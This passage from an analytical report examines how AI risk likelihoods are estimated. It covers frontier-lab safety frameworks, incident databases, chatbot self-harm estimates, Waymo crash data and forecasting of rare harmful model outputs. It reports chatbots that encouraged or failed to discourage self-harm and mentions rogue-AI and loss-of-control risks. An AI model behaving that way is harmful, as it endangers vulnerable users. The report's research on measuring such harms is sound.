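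| What the framework does | Number of subdomains | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Requests some evaluation | 3 | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; governance failure; dangerous capabilities |
| Requests some research | 3 | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness; competitive dynamics |
| Only allows evaluation | 18 | All the others, including discrimination, privacy, misinformation, fraud and overreliance |

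The framework's coverage is incomplete even within the first group. For example, it requests tests of whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons, but not with high-yield explosives or lethal autonomous weapons. Coggins and colleagues also found that it does not require any evaluation, because OpenAI's leadership controls the resources and can act without its safety advisory group. This criticism concerns how binding the policy is, and would apply even if the policy covered all 24 subdomains.

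The coverage figure of 3 out of 24 is a weak basis for criticism. It gives every subdomain equal weight, so it does not show which omissions matter. The gaps that Zeng and colleagues counted in benchmarks have the same limitation. The figure also depends on how the Repository's compilers divided risks into subdomains. If they had split "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" into five subdomains, for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical, nuclear and other weapons, OpenAI's framework would cover 5 of 28. Coverage would rise from 12.5% to 18% without any change in what OpenAI tests.

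OpenAI presents the framework as one part of a larger set of safety measures, and other policies and teams deal with privacy, hateful content and fraud. A policy for catastrophes would serve its purpose badly if it gave equal attention to all 24 subdomains.

Low coverage can therefore be a sensible priority, but only if the criteria leave out the right hazards. To use invented figures, if bad advice from a chatbot seriously injures one person in every 50 million conversations, a billion conversations a day would lead to 20 injuries a day, or 7,300 a year. An attack that injures 100,000 people and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year would lead to an expected 100 injuries a year. Yet the attack could meet all five criteria, while the bad advice would probably fail two, because people got bad advice before AI and the company can correct its model after the first reports.

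A special policy for the attack is reasonable even though the attack has a lower expected harm than bad advice, because nobody can undo a catastrophe, while ordinary product safety work can reduce the injuries from bad advice. But this assumes that somebody is counting those injuries and will act on the count. Otherwise, the criteria exclude the larger harm and no other policy covers it.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the framework covers only specific, named threats that meet every criterion. It no longer covers persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in an earlier version. Thezvi grants that it makes sense to leave out harms that people can deal with after they start. But large-scale persuasion might be hard to reverse, because the people it had persuaded would no longer want to stop it. If so, persuasion meets the "irremediable" criterion, and excluding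 it is a mistake by OpenAI's own standard.

"Measurable" is the hardest criterion to defend. It is a fair condition for setting a threshold, because a threshold needs a test. But using it to choose which hazards deserve work favours those that researchers already know how to test, and NIST warns that a hazard nobody can measure may still be large. Touzet and colleagues similarly complain that public attempts to quantify AI risk depend more on which measurements are available than on reasoning about which risks matter most. OpenAI reduces the problem by naming some areas that it will research without fully evaluating, including AI systems that go rogue. If the company also published a rough estimate of likelihood for the hazards it left out, readers could more easily tell priorities from oversights.

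### The International AI Safety Report 2026

Governments often use the International AI Safety Report as a neutral summary of the evidence. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition, published in February, covers malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It generally describes the evidence for each risk and the weaknesses in that evidence, but doesn't give a probability. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some find it implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe.

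This approach avoids the false precision that Stirling warns about, and it lets readers distinguish harms that are already happening from those that experts dispute. It helps funders less in comparing two disputed harms. "Experts disagree" could describe estimates from 1% to 3% or from one in a million to one in two, and only the first range would be narrow enough for most budget decisions.

The table compares what each document requires and what it accepts as evidence.

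| Document | What it requires on likelihood | Evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, 2023 (voluntary) | Document the likelihood of each identified impact and use it to set priorities | Expected or past use, incident reports, outside feedback or "other data" |
| NIST Generative AI Profile, 2024 (voluntary) | No estimates for its 12 risks; suggests ranking some content harms by likelihood | Some empirical evidence for a risk to be included |
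| ISO 31000, 2018, and ISO/IEC 23894, 2023 (guidance) | Consider likelihood when analysing risks | Data or judgement, in words or numbers |
| EU AI Act, 2024 (law) | Estimate foreseeable risks of high-risk systems; test against thresholds set in advance | Provider's analysis, tests and data from use; no fixed method |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 (voluntary) | Estimate the probability and severity of each identified systemic risk | Model tests, risk modelling and other information; the estimate can be in words |
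| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, 2025 (company policy) | A plausible route to severe harm; no probability | Capability tests and expert judgement |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 (company policy) | An overall assessment of risk in regular reports; no standard numerical scale | Capability tests, threat analysis and evidence about safeguards |
| Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 (company policy) | A foreseeable route to severe harm; no probability | Capability tests and analysis of how harm could occur |
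| International AI Safety Report, 2026 (evidence review) | None; describes evidence and disagreement | Published research and expert judgement |

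## Incident databases as a source of base rates

NIST's framework lets organisations base likelihoods on public incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists estimating insurance risks among the uses of such reports. Incident databases hold thousands of past cases, but base rates are hard to derive from them because their counts of harms are incomplete and they don't record exposure.

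### Three databases and their definitions

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database, modeled on aviation's accident records, so that engineers and managers could learn from other people's failures. Volunteers submit links, mostly to news articles, and editors decide which ones describe an incident. Aviation authorities send investigators to crashes, but these editors rely on the linked reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka conclude in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics.

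The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

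AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", also takes submissions from the public, and it covers more than harmful events. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, cite an entry about Adobe training an image generator on pictures made with competitors' products, which might not count as an incident in other databases.

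| Database | What counts as an incident | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Incident number 1,618 (end of July 2026) |
| OECD monitor | An event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to one of a set list of harms; a "hazard" could plausibly lead to one | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
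| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | 905 (May 2024) |

Incident database totals reflect editorial methods as much as harm. The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database both cover the whole world, but they grow at very different rates. The OECD monitor's total rose by about 1,300, or 23 a day, in the eight weeks to 10 November 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July, or fewer than two a day.

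Duplication explains part of the difference. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a news story about a death and a report on the lawsuit months later can become two incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 77 entries from 2025 that matched a question about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left three separate cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 incidents, excluded the OECD monitor because of its automatic selection and broader definition.

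Selection by people is also vulnerable because few people do it. Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. If one of them stopped submitting, the number of recorded incidents could fall without any change in AI. The selection rules can also change. The database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules for accepting and rejecting reports, because experts disagree on what counts as AI.

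### From a harm to a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through before it appears in a public database. Each removes different harms:

1. Someone has to detect the harm. If a credit-scoring model marks down everyone in certain postcodes, an applicant who is refused a loan may never learn why.
2. Someone has to attribute it to AI. A patient who takes a wrong dose may blame the doctor who signed the summary and not the software that drafted it.
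3. A record has to exist and survive. A conversation that a user deletes leaves little for anyone to examine.
4. Somebody who knows about the record has to disclose it. Companies have reputations to protect, and governments may keep terrorism-related cases secret.
5. The database has to pick up the report. Its contributors and software find English-language news most easily.
6. The report has to fit the database's definition, which usually excludes gradual harms such as a loss of skills.

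A harm must pass all six filters to reach the database, so its chances of passing each one multiply. To use invented figures, if one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter and another has a 50% chance, about 53% of the first kind would reach the database (0.9⁶) and 1.6% of the second (0.5⁶). If both were equally common, the database would show 34 times as many of the first. A fatal crash involving a driverless car is close to the first kind, because regulators investigate it and reporters write about it, while the biased credit model is closer to the second.

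Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 child-related incidents for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The most common specific harm to individual children was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, many involving fake nude images. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79.

Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation is the more common harm. A fake image that circulates around a school leads to police reports and news stories, while a child's growing dependence on a chatbot happens in private and may never produce an event to report. Their codebook also had headings for desensitisation and the erosion of trust in public information. They assigned no incidents to either, though some probably occurred.

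The incidents are also not independent. One popular app can generate dozens of reports, and different databases may record related events separately, so 100 entries might reflect 100 faulty products or only one. The reports come mostly from English-language sources, and every account came from an adult, such as a journalist or a lawyer, rather than from the child. The classifications are uncertain too. Two researchers coded each incident, and their agreement was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure behind it, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.80 is the usual standard for firm conclusions.

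These biases also distort comparisons of incident shares with research attention.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = E × h × r,

where E is exposure, h is the harm per unit of exposure and r is the share of harms that reach the database. A rising count shows only that the product rose.

Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times in one year, it does harm once in every 100,000 uses, and a database records 10% of the harms. That makes 100 harms and 10 records. The next year people use it 30 million times, it does harm once in every 200,000 uses, and the database records 20% of the harms because journalists have become interested. That makes 150 harms and 30 records. The number of records has tripled and the number of harms has risen by half, although each use is now half as likely to do harm.

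Press reports usually give only the number of incidents. In a *TIME* article on how AI's potential for harm had become clearer, Booth (2026) wrote, citing the AI Incident Database, that reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, or by a factor of 2.25 over the two years. If AI use grew faster than that, and the share of harms reported stayed the same, the average use became safer.

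According to the OECD's website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share corrects for one bias, since a boom in AI coverage would otherwise raise the count by itself. But the number of news articles does not measure exposure to AI. More stories about AI companies' stock prices, for example, would lower the share of incidents without making anybody safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* accordingly describes its results as patterns of media coverage, some rising, some falling and some intermittent.

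### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm per exposure for one of the most serious harms in the databases. They began by asking how many conversations per year involve a US user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI encouraging these or failing to discourage them. This question defines both the harm and the exposure to it.

The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both entries from 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests, and three were general accounts of the problem, including one about OpenAI's statement on its users. Some of the increase therefore came from people studying the harm.

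No public source gives the number of harmful conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users, kept the roughly 18% who live in the United States, and scaled the result up to cover other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied a rate OpenAI published in October 2025: about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The result for January 2024 is about 51,000 relevant conversations a week.

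Mengesha and colleagues also relied on OpenAI for the share of undesirable replies. OpenAI had tested several models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From its results, they assumed a share of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as newer models replaced older ones.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
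| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harm per conversation therefore fell by nearly half. (The paper inverts the last ratio, printing 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3.) The database entries, the estimated total and the estimated rate each lead to a different conclusion about whether the problem got worse. A researcher needs the rate to tell whether safety training is working, while a funder deciding whether the problem deserves money should look first at the total, which rose by two-thirds even as the chatbots improved.

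### How much the estimate depends on OpenAI

The fall in the rate depends much less on the user numbers than it seems to. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad replies, so dividing harmful conversations by relevant ones gives back that share, averaged over the year. If the true share of users in these conversations were 0.3% instead of 0.15% in both years, the totals for relevant and harmful conversations would both double, and the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%.

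The result therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's tests and on the assumption that every chatbot behaves in real conversations as OpenAI's models did in those tests. But OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the tests, so bad replies may be less common in ordinary ones, which would make the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million too high. OpenAI published no results for models older than GPT-4o, although people used older models for part of 2024. Chatbots also tend to behave worse in very long conversations, and many of the reported suicides followed thousands of messages.

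ChatGPT may also be a poor guide to other products. Most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers, some of whom used companion apps that play a character and tend to agree with the user. If these apps did not improve in 2025, an average dominated by ChatGPT would not show this. By May 2026, Google had not published a figure for Gemini comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%.

The totals also depend on the assumption that 0.15% is constant over two years and the same for every chatbot, and they include one conversation per affected user per week. They indicate little about severity, since a reply that fails to discourage self-harm may or may not lead to an injury. They also don't subtract the harm that chatbots prevent by persuading someone to seek help.

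Mengesha and colleagues allowed for error with a simulation. They assigned each estimate a range, from half to double the central figure for harm and from two-thirds to one and a half times for exposure, and drew random values many times. Each draw falls into one of four classes:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

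A draw in which either trend is nearly flat counts as unclassifiable. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

The 58.6% is lower than the share of draws in which the rate fell while exposure rose, because the method reduces the weight of all four classes when the direction of a trend is in doubt. With the rounded estimates, the rate fell while exposure rose in about 82% of draws, and both rose in about 14%. The method subtracts 14% from 82%, which leaves about 69%. It divides that weight among the four classes and assigns the rest to unclassifiable. Mitigating gets 82/96 of the 69%, or about 59%.

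The ranges are rough guesses. The harm and exposure estimates use the same user numbers and the same 0.15%, so errors in those inputs would largely cancel out in the rate. The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, so it overstates the uncertainty from those inputs. It also can't show whether OpenAI's test results apply to other companies' chatbots. The 58.6% is best treated as a summary of the analysts' judgement.

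### An index for all frontier AI

Insurers would like a figure for AI as a whole that is comparable to deaths per mile driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff at several insurance firms, builds one from public data. Its incident index averages reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned. Its usage index averages the numbers of users, messages and tokens (the units of text that models process) with companies' spending on AI models.

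From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index rose to 19 times. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%. To test this result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with one or two of the data series removed at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions.

That test shows that no single series produced the result, but it cannot detect a bias that most of the series share. Several biases affect the incident index:

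- News reports rise with public interest in AI and may fall as failures become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting is the larger effect, which would make the fall in the ratio look too steep.
- Companies that spend more on detecting misuse find more of it, so their figures can rise while their products become safer.
- Banned accounts and removed content include harms that the companies prevented.
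- Lawsuits depend on what lawyers think they can win, and most of those in the data are American.

The usage index could also rise much faster than the number of opportunities for harm. Google's token count includes the AI text in its search results, and newer models use many more tokens to answer the same question.

One comparison in the report avoids some of these problems because both figures come from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. That comparison covers a single year and still reflects changes in how hard OpenAI looked for violations. But the gap between a 12% fall in one year and an 80% fall in two suggests that the size of the fall depends heavily on the choice of data.

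The index also does not account for severity. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, and contrast a refund policy that a chatbot invented in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Losses can rise even as the number of incidents per use falls, and that rate does not give the likelihood of a catastrophe that has yet to happen.

### Harms with no usable denominator

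Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to other harms and could not classify several of them. They leave a harm unclassified when the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, or when experts can't agree on one.

The base rate of AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms is hard to estimate from incident data. In Verizon's yearly data, breaches at financial firms known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The data did not give the firm's size for most of the sector's breaches, so the fall could easily be noise. The number of attempted attacks is even harder to estimate, because attackers don't report the ones that fail. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that did not.

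Wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition were also unclassifiable. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, all of which had reached the courts or the press. State and local police run most facial recognition searches, and nobody systematically counts them. Without that count, two cases a year could mean that the technology rarely leads to wrongful arrests or that few of them become public.

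The evidence of harm is better for investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or voices). The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, but the FBI's 2024 report had no such category, so it gives no earlier figure for comparison. Mengesha and colleagues thought exposure had probably grown faster than harm, as people learned to recognise the scams, but they couldn't establish this because nobody records the scams that people see and ignore.

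Deliberate harms are a general problem for this approach because exposure depends on how many people criminals target, and criminals choose their targets and methods partly to avoid detection. Exposure to a chatbot's mistakes, by contrast, grows with its use, which its maker can count. Mengesha and colleagues could calculate a crash rate for driverless cars because US regulators require companies to report crashes and the industry estimates the miles driven.

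### Bounds on what goes unreported

Analysts may be able to set limits on the true rate of harm even when nobody knows how many harms go unreported. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend a method from the economist Charles Manski called *partial identification*. The analyst works out the highest and lowest rates that the data allow, without assuming that the missing cases resemble the recorded ones.

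Suppose chatbot A has 30 reported harms per million conversations and chatbot B has 10, so that A looks three times as dangerous. Let ρ be the largest share of harms that might be missing from either figure. A's true figure is then between 30 and 30/(1 − ρ), and B's is between 10 and 10/(1 − ρ). The lowest possible ratio occurs if all of A's harms were reported and as many of B's as possible were missed, and the highest if the reverse happened. The true ratio therefore lies between

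3(1 − ρ) and 3/(1 − ρ).

| Largest share of harms that may be missing | Lowest possible ratio of A to B | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 6 |
| 67% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 30 |

If up to half of the harms may be missing from the reports, chatbot A is still the more dangerous one. Once more than two-thirds may be missing, we cannot tell from the reports which is worse. For many AI harms, the missing share is probably well above two-thirds. Older US surveys cited by Mengesha and colleagues found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud, or one in 21, complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau.

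Further assumptions can narrow the range. Complaints of investment fraud rose about 1.5-fold from 2024 to 2025. If between 4% and 6% of victims complained in each year, the number of victims grew by a factor of 1.0 to 2.3. If the share who complained was the same in both years, whatever it was, the number of victims also grew about 1.5-fold.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because a stable bias cancels out. The argument works for a complaints office that has run the same way for years. It is weaker for chatbots and self-harm, where the first lawsuits probably made families, lawyers and reporters more likely to connect later deaths with AI. If the share of cases reported rose from 1 in 60 to 1 in 10, database entries would rise sixfold even if the number of actual cases stayed the same.

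These bounds also assume that every report describes a real harm of the kind being counted. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near-harms, and the OECD monitor contains duplicates, so their raw totals can overstate some harms. Mengesha and colleagues still consider a database count a reasonable minimum for most harms, because so many incidents go unreported. A hazard list could give the count as a minimum, noting that a harm happened at least six times in a given year and that the true number is unknown.

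### Who has to report

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce the bias from relying on news. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed these laws in May 2026, two months before amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Must the reports become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No |
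| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | No |

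The EU's rules cover the most organisations, because the systems they class as high-risk include ordinary tools for tasks such as hiring. But the reports go to different authorities, which do not have to combine or publish them. Each report can lead to an investigation of one company, and the AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

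The two American laws will provide little data for base rates even if companies comply fully. They cover events that should be extremely rare, so most years may have no catastrophic harms to report, and a few years without one would be too little evidence to estimate a risk of one in 1,000 a year. Neither law would cover a legal chatbot's invented citations or a companion app's bad advice to one teenager.

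Trout and colleagues propose adding a voluntary, anonymous reporting system at NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation, which could collect near-misses that companies would otherwise not disclose. They also propose a shared database in which insurers combine public reports with their customers' private ones. Insurers know how many policies they have sold as well as how many claims they have paid, so they could supply a denominator for the harms they cover, although claims would miss any harm that nobody is liable for.

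Better reporting of incidents would still leave exposure unknown in most cases. The self-harm estimate was possible mainly because OpenAI chose to publish how many of its users have conversations about self-harm and how well its models respond. None of these reporting duties requires OpenAI to keep publishing these figures or other companies to start.

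## Frequencies from testing and from monitoring deployed systems

A company can measure how often its AI system fails without waiting for anyone to report an incident. It can run the system many times before release and count the failures, or check samples of real use afterwards. Either way, the company knows how many times the system could have failed, which incident databases don't record. The main difficulty is that the worst failures are rare, so a test may not produce any.

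### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials produce no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. Analysts usually take the upper bound on p to be the value at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

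p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one test in 20 would finish without a failure.

A developer that tries 10,000 prompts and sees no harmful answers can put the rate below about 3 in 10,000. In a service with a billion conversations, that rate would allow up to 300,000 harmful ones. If the true rate were one in 100,000, 90% of such tests would produce no harmful answers, but the service would still produce about 10,000 harmful conversations. To show that there would be fewer than 100, the developer would need about 30 million prompts without a harmful answer.

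The bound is much looser when a test spreads its requests over many hazards. AIR-Bench has about 18 requests for each of its 314 types of risk. A model that refused all 18 requests of one type might still comply with as many as 15% of such requests.

Even these bounds assume a well-designed test. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 requests reworded 100 times each, and the rewordings of each request all succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is 100 and the bound is 3%. If the software that grades the answers misses half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles. The test prompts must also resemble what users will ask.

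The rule gives an upper bound, not a best estimate. A test could find no cases of a harm whether the harm is impossible or happens twice in 10,000 trials. Someone with other evidence, such as the record of similar models, may reasonably believe the rate is far below 3/n.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

Driverless cars have the best public data of this kind, because miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same formula in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, to calculate how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles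 an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers. Measuring a rate precisely takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, over 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need about 11 billion miles.

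Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts here are calculated from its published crash reductions.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
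| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

With so many expected crashes, the reductions in the table are far too large to be due to chance.

### Why the death rate is still uncertain

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but this does not show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because the calculation applies only if nobody dies. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. In January 2025, someone died in San Francisco when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. With at least two deaths, the upper bound on the death rate is at least 2.3 per 100 million miles, more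 than twice the human rate of 1.09. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 1.10, slightly above the human rate.

Removing the crashes that the Waymos probably couldn't have prevented would bias the comparison, because the human figures also include drivers whom somebody else hit. Another such crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's data covers. *Man dies after being hit by car* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a car hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died.

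Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its cars have had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so the result is consistent with anything from a large improvement to none.

Waymo's cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are among the leading causes of fatal crashes. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This indirect evidence makes it likely that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, though the simulation results depend on how realistic the simulations are.

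More driving could settle the question within a few years. If nobody else died after the two earlier deaths and the one in Dallas, the upper bound would fall below 1.09 once Waymo had driven a total of about 710 million miles. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 710 million in the second half of 2028. Each further death would add more than 100 million miles to the total needed.

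### How the human comparison works

The crash rates for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

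Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers also have to use the same unit. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles also has a rate of one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing that rate with the human rate per crash would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous, although each vehicle crashed equally often. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers.

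The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles on public roads from 2021 to 2024, and judged only 22% serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result is close to Waymo's own, so it is less likely that the company's method explains the gap between its cars and human drivers.

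IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

The results also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, which is the right comparison for measuring how robotaxis change overall safety. A city deciding whether to let them replace taxis would want a comparison with taxi drivers. The group Impact NYC attempted one and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of serious or fatal ones than New York's for-hire vehicles. The transport writer Miller (2026) calls that claim wrong. Waymo says no public data on taxis and ride-hailing cover a wide enough range of crashes and miles to make the comparison.

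A good average can also hide a problem in particular conditions. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Nobody was hurt, and the human comparison leaves out freeways, so the ban doesn't contradict the 82% reduction. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Earlier versions of the cars drove many of the 271.3 million miles. Chatbot companies replace their models more often, so they have even less time to collect evidence on each one.

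### Extrapolating from small tests

Developers can learn more from a test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at Anthropic, defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces a harmful answer. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost always look safe if a tester tries it once, and so will a query with a probability of one in a billion. Developers can use the pattern of differences between these probabilities to predict what to expect from a larger set of queries.

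The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. It then assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then

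log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints log n − b in the last step, which seems to be a slip.) The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

An example with invented figures shows how quickly the forecast can rise. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Under the straight-line assumption, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the size of the exponent by the same factor, here from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78.

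| Number of queries | Chance of harm from the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

To check the extreme value method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the worst query's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, made larger errors and underestimated the probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

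Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, which is accurate enough to tell a one in a million danger from a one in 100 danger. That is often what a developer needs to know. But some errors were much larger, and the average error in the logarithm was 1.7, or a factor of about 50. For most of the tests, the researchers also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because that took little computation, but a real answer could give the same instructions in many other ways.

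Small risks can add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries, with an average error of about a factor of 20.

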